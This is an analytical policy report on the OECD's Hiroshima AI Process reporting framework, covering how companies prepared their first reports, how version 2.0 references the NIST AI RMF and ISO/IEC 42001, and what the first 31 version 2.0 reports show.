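*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a University of Tokyo paper, draws on 2025 interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, seven of them Japanese and four American. In most cases, the interviewees had drafted the answers. Some had mainly reorganised information that was already public, while others had to collect new data inside the company and write additional documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to other departments and coordinate with them.

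Existing documents were not always enough. Companies that sell to other businesses often had material prepared for clients but were less used to explaining themselves to the public. Many interviewees could not tell what information some questions required or how much detail to give, and some did not know whether to write about a particular model or the whole company.

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) base the advice in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* on these experiences. Their worksheet lists the questions with example answers generalised from the April 2025 reports, and staff fill it in from their organisation's existing materials. They suggest starting with AI usage guidelines, risk management policies, sustainability reports, press releases and technical blogs. Companies can attach public documents, but should summarise the main points in the text instead of relying on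 links alone. The handbook also covers the other steps, including appointing a coordinator, dividing the seven sections among departments, holding meetings and obtaining approval. It assumes that an organisation already has a fairly developed system of AI governance.

The Japanese telecommunications company KDDI used a generative AI model to draft answers to the questions from public sources. Koichi Takagi of KDDI explains in the handbook that the model produced first drafts "within seconds". Relying on public sources avoided the risk of disclosing confidential information. Staff then checked the drafts and made the final decisions, and KDDI consulted internal stakeholders and obtained executive approval before submitting.

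KDDI's experience shows that a company with good public documentation can draft its report with almost no effort. Most of an ISO/IEC 42001 file is internal, however, so a model working only from public sources has no access to it. The resulting report may be clearer and better organised than the documents behind it, but it will add little to what was already public.

Neither the interviews nor the handbook gives the number of hours that companies spent. Three to four hours is a believable time for one person to complete the online form once everyone has agreed on the answers, but it is almost certainly too low as an estimate of total effort for companies that had to gather new data or consult several departments. The evidence on small firms is even weaker, because all 11 companies interviewed were large and none of the five small and medium-sized organisations among the first 19 took part.

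Some of the work on the first reports may be more useful in the second year than in the first. According to Ema and colleagues' handbook, Microsoft set up processes it can reuse for future transparency reports. Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, gained structured material that its business teams now use to explain its governance to clients.

### What companies wanted from interoperability

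Business groups welcomed the framework, mostly for its potential. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) called it "a promising potential tool" for coherent global governance of AI. The group thought the common format could make companies' risk measures easier to compare, and argued that interoperable regulation helps firms that work in several countries. It issued the statement on 14 April 2025, before the OECD published the first round of reports, so it could not draw on companies' experience of whether the format saved work.

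After a year of experience, Salesforce made a stronger case that companies need a common framework and language. In the OECD blog post *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (July 2026), Paula Goldman, the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, describes regulatory fragmentation as a main obstacle to responsible adoption of AI. She argues that countries define risk and transparency differently, which creates "compliance headaches".

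The problem she describes is real, but a voluntary questionnaire can do little about it alone. A company that must report to a regulator still has to do so after reporting to the OECD, unless the regulator accepts the same report or at least asks for the same information. Some people Ema and colleagues interviewed hoped for this kind of link with national laws. Japan may come closest, since the handbook says its government plans to align national guidelines with the Hiroshima framework, following a 2025 law that makes businesses responsible for the transparency of their AI.

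Companies' recorded wishes were therefore more about laws than about NIST or ISO. This may partly reflect what the researchers asked. Their published sample questions include national law as a topic for Japanese interviewees, but none is about whether a company had reused certification documents.

The clearest evidence is of duplication within the questionnaire itself. Several interviewees said it was too long and had overlapping content, as participants in the 2024 pilot had. Bogen and colleagues also list duplication among the concerns that the framework's organisers need to address, along with cost and the framework's unclear place among other governance efforts. Neither they nor the Tokyo interviews measure how much work companies repeated for different frameworks, so the OECD's promise of less redundancy remained untested after the first round.

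### What an ISO certificate proves about a report

An ISO certificate cited in a report confirms very little of what the company has written, and the OECD does not check the substance of the answers either. The auditors who certified Microsoft compared its management of two Copilot products with the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. They did not audit its answers to the OECD's 39 questions, most of which concern the whole company. The certificate does not cover the Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, or the promise in Microsoft's report to pause development if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

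Even for Copilot, the certificate covers the management system, not each safeguard. The audit took place in early 2025, so it cannot have checked whether Microsoft later introduced the testing methods that its report described as planned. A certificate's scope can also change after a report is published. IT Brief UK reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's ISO 42001 certification had come to also include Foundry and GitHub Copilot.

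Outside evidence would have helped, because most answers were hard to check. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or trying out. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Many questions also began with some form of "Does your organization", so a company could confirm that it had a privacy policy, for example, without explaining what the policy does.

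The OECD states in the disclaimer on its reporting site that taking part in the framework "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks". A company therefore cannot present its report to an auditor as proof that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, although auditors might find some of the facts they need in it.

Researchers disagree about how the framework should handle audits. Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose which parts of a report were independently audited, by whom, when, and what the auditors found. Ema and colleagues would leave audits to separate mechanisms, and their handbook presents the absence of "ISO-style audits" as an advantage for companies with limited resources. The two positions can be combined, because asking companies to describe audits they have already had would not oblige a small firm to pay for one. It would also let readers see that Microsoft's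 certificate covered two products.

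## Version 2.0 and its references to NIST and ISO, 2026

Version 1.0 did not mention NIST or ISO. Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in Paris on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries, names one or both in eight places. In its launch notice, the OECD (2026) said that aligning the form with the Code and "other widely used risk management approaches" supports interoperability. The OECD made a similar claim in 2025, but readers can now check it against the questionnaire's wording.

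### What changed in May 2026

Respondents to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now tick their role at the top of the form. Model developers build and train models, application developers build products or services on top of them, and deployers use those applications in real settings. Symbols beside each question show which roles it is recommended for. Of the 31 numbered questions, 22 are recommended for deployers, and only question 18, on the sources of training data, is recommended for model developers alone. This brings the form closer to the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, which were meant from the start for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it.

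Most questions now combine tick-boxes or a yes/no choice with a written answer. The new form has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, but it also has more than 40 lettered follow-ups, some of which apply only after a yes. It may still take less time to complete, because ticking boxes is quicker than writing. The OECD also added an optional request for the staff time and annual cost of "compliance activities". Answers could provide some of the missing evidence on cost, but they would cover compliance in general, not the hours spent on the report.

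After most questions, companies can name the tools and metrics they use, either by choosing from the online OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or by proposing new entries. In question 7, they do this for six stages of a system's life, from planning to monitoring. A company that keeps a list of its testing tools for NIST's Measure function could copy much of it here.

The OECD also restored mentions of some of the dangers it had dropped from version 1.0. Question 1 includes a box for companies that set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity or dangerous autonomy.

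### Where NIST and ISO appear

| Place in the form | What the OECD names | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 | Outside frameworks its risk categories follow |
| Note to 1A | NIST AI RMF, ISO 31000 | How it decides that a severe risk is unreasonable |
| 3A | ISO/IEC, as standards bodies | Who has access to its channels for reporting risks and incidents |
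| 5A | ISO/IEC 27001, 42001, 23894 and 42005; NIST AI RMF | Standards it uses or helps develop for assessing risk |
| Question 6 | ISO/IEC, as standards bodies | Partners in reducing risks with broad social and economic effects |
| 11.A | NIST Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether its security policies follow recognised standards |
| Question 12 | ISO/IEC 30111 and 29147 | Whether its vulnerability disclosure programme follows such standards |
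| Question 25 | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001; NIST AI RMF | Standards behind its risk management and governance policies |

The NIST AI RMF appears in four of these places and ISO/IEC 42001 in three, always as an example or an option. The OECD cites no NIST outcome or ISO clause in the form. Companies no longer have to decide whether a national framework such as NIST's counts as an international standard. 11.A also fills the gap that version 1.0 left on information security.

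The note to 1A may help ordinary companies most. It distinguishes thresholds based on what a model can do, as in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from thresholds based on how severe, widespread or reversible a harm would be, and refers to NIST and ISO 31000 for the second kind. A company with a conventional risk process can therefore answer a question that seems written for the largest developers. NIST and ISO 31000 both leave the choice of threshold to the organisation.

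Questions 5A and 25 overlap. A company that uses ISO/IEC 42001 for everything ticks the ISO box in both, then describes its standards in 25.A. This is a minor example of the repetition that participants had complained about since 2024.

### What a tick establishes

A company that ticks the NIST box in 5A publicly states that it uses the framework or contributes to it. Readers can count these statements across companies, which was hardly possible with the free text of version 1.0, and customers can ask a company to support its statement with evidence.

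The ISO box is less informative. It names four standards after an "e.g.", which allows for others, so a firm certified only under ISO/IEC 27001 for information security ticks the same box as one whose AI management system is certified under ISO/IEC 42001. A company that both contributes to standards and uses them doesn't have to say which it does for each box.

A company can clear up some of this in its written answer to 25.A, if it chooses to be specific. But the OECD still provides no field for a certificate's scope, date or auditor, although four months earlier Bogen and colleagues had recommended disclosing such details about audits. The OECD still publishes reports without verifying their content, so a tick shows only that a company says it uses a standard, not how well it does so or for which products.

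### A worked example

An imaginary software company builds an AI assistant for banks on another firm's model. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the assistant and has written a NIST AI RMF profile for its work. The pairings below are an illustration, not an OECD mapping.

| Question | Records that help | What staff must rewrite | What has no source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: types of risk | ISO 6.1.2 and 6.1.4 (risk and impact assessment); NIST Map 1 and 5 | The categories in the internal risk register | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, unless the profile includes them |
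| 1A: unreasonable risk | ISO 6.1.1 (risk criteria); NIST Map 1.5 (risk tolerance) | Internal scores, as a plain account of what the company would not release | Safeguards that increase with a model's capabilities |
| 2.A: decision to deploy | ISO 6.1.3 (risk treatment), A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5 (validation and deployment); NIST Measure 2 and Manage 1 | Sign-off records, without names or client details | Independent tests of the assistant, if nobody commissioned any |
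| 5A: standards used | The certificate and the NIST profile | Nothing, as two ticks are enough | Nothing |
| 7A: risk management as a whole | ISO 6.1.3, 8.1 to 8.4 and 9.3 (treatment, operation and management review); NIST Govern 1 and Manage 1 to 4 | Several procedures, as one description | Separate treatment of AI agents, if the procedures cover all systems alike |

For question 1, the company ticks the boxes for an internal taxonomy and for outside frameworks, and names NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 in the space provided. Its categories may look rather general. Adams, a member of the British Standards Institution, reports in the blog post *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001* that early adopters argue for treating AI risks like any other risk. A risk register built that way might file a wrong answer about a customer's mortgage under "operational risk", which would mean little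 to an outside reader.

Question 1A needs more thought. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, so it should already have something in writing, perhaps a rule that any risk scoring above 15 out of 25 goes to a committee. That rule would be useless to readers without the scoring method, so staff would have to explain which harms reach that score and what the committee can stop. The OECD also allows companies without formal thresholds to describe their decision criteria instead, which suits this company well.

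The closest match is question 2.A, in which the OECD asks who decides whether a system meets its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead, on what evidence, and with which approvals and safeguards. NIST already expects an organisation to make this decision under Manage 1.1, and a good sign-off record contains nearly all the information the OECD requests. However, the ISO audit covered only the management system, so it cannot replace independent testing.

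Question 7A probably takes the most work, even though the company has more records for it than for any other question. The OECD asks for a "consolidated description" of how the practices fit together, how often the company reviews them and what triggers a review. Minutes of management reviews under clause 9.3 provide the dates, but somebody still has to read half a dozen procedures and write the description.

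So the company can reuse its documents for all five questions, but it still has to write something for each one except 5A. A frontier model developer would rely less on the ISO file, particularly for 1A, where its own safety framework would be the better source.

### What only one side covers

Some questions have little or no counterpart in either framework. In themes 6 and 7, the OECD asks about investment in safety research, digital literacy programmes and projects for the public good. Question 20 is about publishing statistics on how people use AI, and comes from commitments that companies made at the AI summit in New Delhi. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no reason to look at any of this. For question 29, a NIST user can partly draw on Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of AI. NIST's Generative AI Profile also helps with the questions on marking AI-generated content.

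In the other direction, the OECD asks nothing about internal audit, the statement of applicability or document control, which take up much of a certified company's effort. It asks how often a company reviews its policies, but not whether anyone independent of the team checked that staff follow them. The six lifecycle stages in question 7 end with operation and monitoring, so a company has no obvious place to describe its plan for shutting down old systems, which NIST expects under Govern 1.7.

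### The OECD's due diligence guidance

A more detailed comparison appeared in 2026 in another OECD document, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It applies the OECD's standards for responsible business to companies that supply, build or use AI, in six steps. At the start of each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks, 18 of them for the first step. The entries for the Code, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST are these:

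| Due diligence step | Code actions | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed in policies and management | 4, 5, 7 | Clauses 4 to 10; A.2, A.5.2 | Govern |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2, 8.4; A.5 | Govern 1 and 4, Map 1 to 5 |
| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm | 1, 2, 6, 7, 11 | 6.1.3, 8.3; A.5, A.7 | Map 1, Manage 1 to 4 |
| 4. Track results | 4 | 8.1, 9, 10; A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8, A.8.4 | Measure 1 and 4 |
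| 5. Communicate | 4, 5 | 7.4; A.6.2.7, A.8.2, A.8.4, A.8.5 | Manage 4 |
| 6. Provide remedy | None | None | None |

This is the nearest thing to an official crosswalk between the Code, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST. Someone preparing a report could look up the Code actions for a theme and find a short list of clauses to check. But the lists have odd gaps. Action 3, which calls for public transparency reports, appears in none of them, although the OECD's advice under step 5 uses very similar wording about a system's capabilities and limitations. NIST's Measure 2, which covers most system testing, is also missing, although the advice under step 4 closely follows Measure 2's first outcome.

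The glossary adds to the confusion about testing because it matches the OECD's term "assess" with NIST's "measure", while the table for the assessment step lists Map and leaves Measure to the tracking step. Other pairs of terms are clearer. "Define" corresponds to NIST's "map", and "treat" to "manage", though the last two differ in scope. NIST allows a company to respond to a risk by transferring or accepting it, whereas "treat" in the guidance means stopping, preventing or reducing it. A company would need to explain an entry marked "accepted" in its NIST risk register before it could count as treatment.

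The clearest substantive difference is the empty row for remedy. Under the guidance, a company that caused or contributed to harm should help put it right, for instance through compensation. The OECD says other frameworks cover remedy and the involvement of affected people less fully. OECD Watch, a civil society network, complains that the guidance only implies these gaps. That seems a fair criticism, because readers have to notice for themselves that NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code are absent from the last table.

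According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the overview page for the questionnaire, the framework aligns with the due diligence guidance. Version 2.0 covers most of the guidance's first five steps, and 5A has a box for companies that use the guidance. But it has no question about how a company compensates or otherwise helps people its systems have harmed, although the OECD considers that part of the guidance its own main contribution. The guidance also has a separate group for suppliers of inputs such as data, chips and finance, who would have to tick "Other" in the questionnaire.

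### A count for EU rules, but not for NIST or ISO

*Bridging frameworks*, an OECD blog post published in September 2026 by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 in June with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements covered by the EU rules, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment". A similar count would help show how version 2.0 relates to the NIST and ISO frameworks.

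If "these" means the covered questions, as the wording suggests, about 46% of the whole questionnaire has strong or partial alignment with the EU rules (0.58 × 0.80). Another 34% or so would cover the same subjects as the rules but match them only weakly. Because the 46% includes partial matches, the share of questions that a company could answer with little rewriting may be much smaller. Ségerie and Salter conclude that signatories of the EU code can reuse much of the same evidence. This is plausible for developers of large models, but the percentages measure how much the texts overlap and can't be used to estimate how much time a company would save.

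No equivalent count seems to exist for the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, though one would not be hard to make. Saxton (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, matched a personal set of AI controls to 65 items of the ISO standard, marking each match as direct or partial and rating confidence in it. Saxton's companion page, *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), does the same for all 72 NIST outcomes. Saxton drafted both with AI assistance on 9 November and reviewed them the next day. One person's mapping of their own controls is not a standard of rigour to follow, but the OECD has enough staff to map its 31-question form more carefully.

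### The first 31 reports

Organisations had submitted 31 reports under version 2.0 by the end of September 2026, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. Four more followed in November. At the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, but some, including Mistral AI and SoftBank, had no version 2.0 report on the OECD's list by 19 November. About half of the 31 organisations had also reported under version 1.0. Nine were French, compared with none in the first round. The 31 included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean school.

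The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) explains that the new format lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) shows why both are needed. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, which is also one of the boxes in question 2. Sixteen describe how they include agents in risk management across a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

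The 12 companies that account for the fall from 20 to eight may still have ticked the box honestly, since a specific practice can be narrower than a full system assessment. But the fall suggests how much detail a tick can leave out. Likewise, the number of ISO ticks in 5A is only an upper limit on how many companies use ISO/IEC 42001, and readers will have to check the answers to 25.A to find out how many mean that standard. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.
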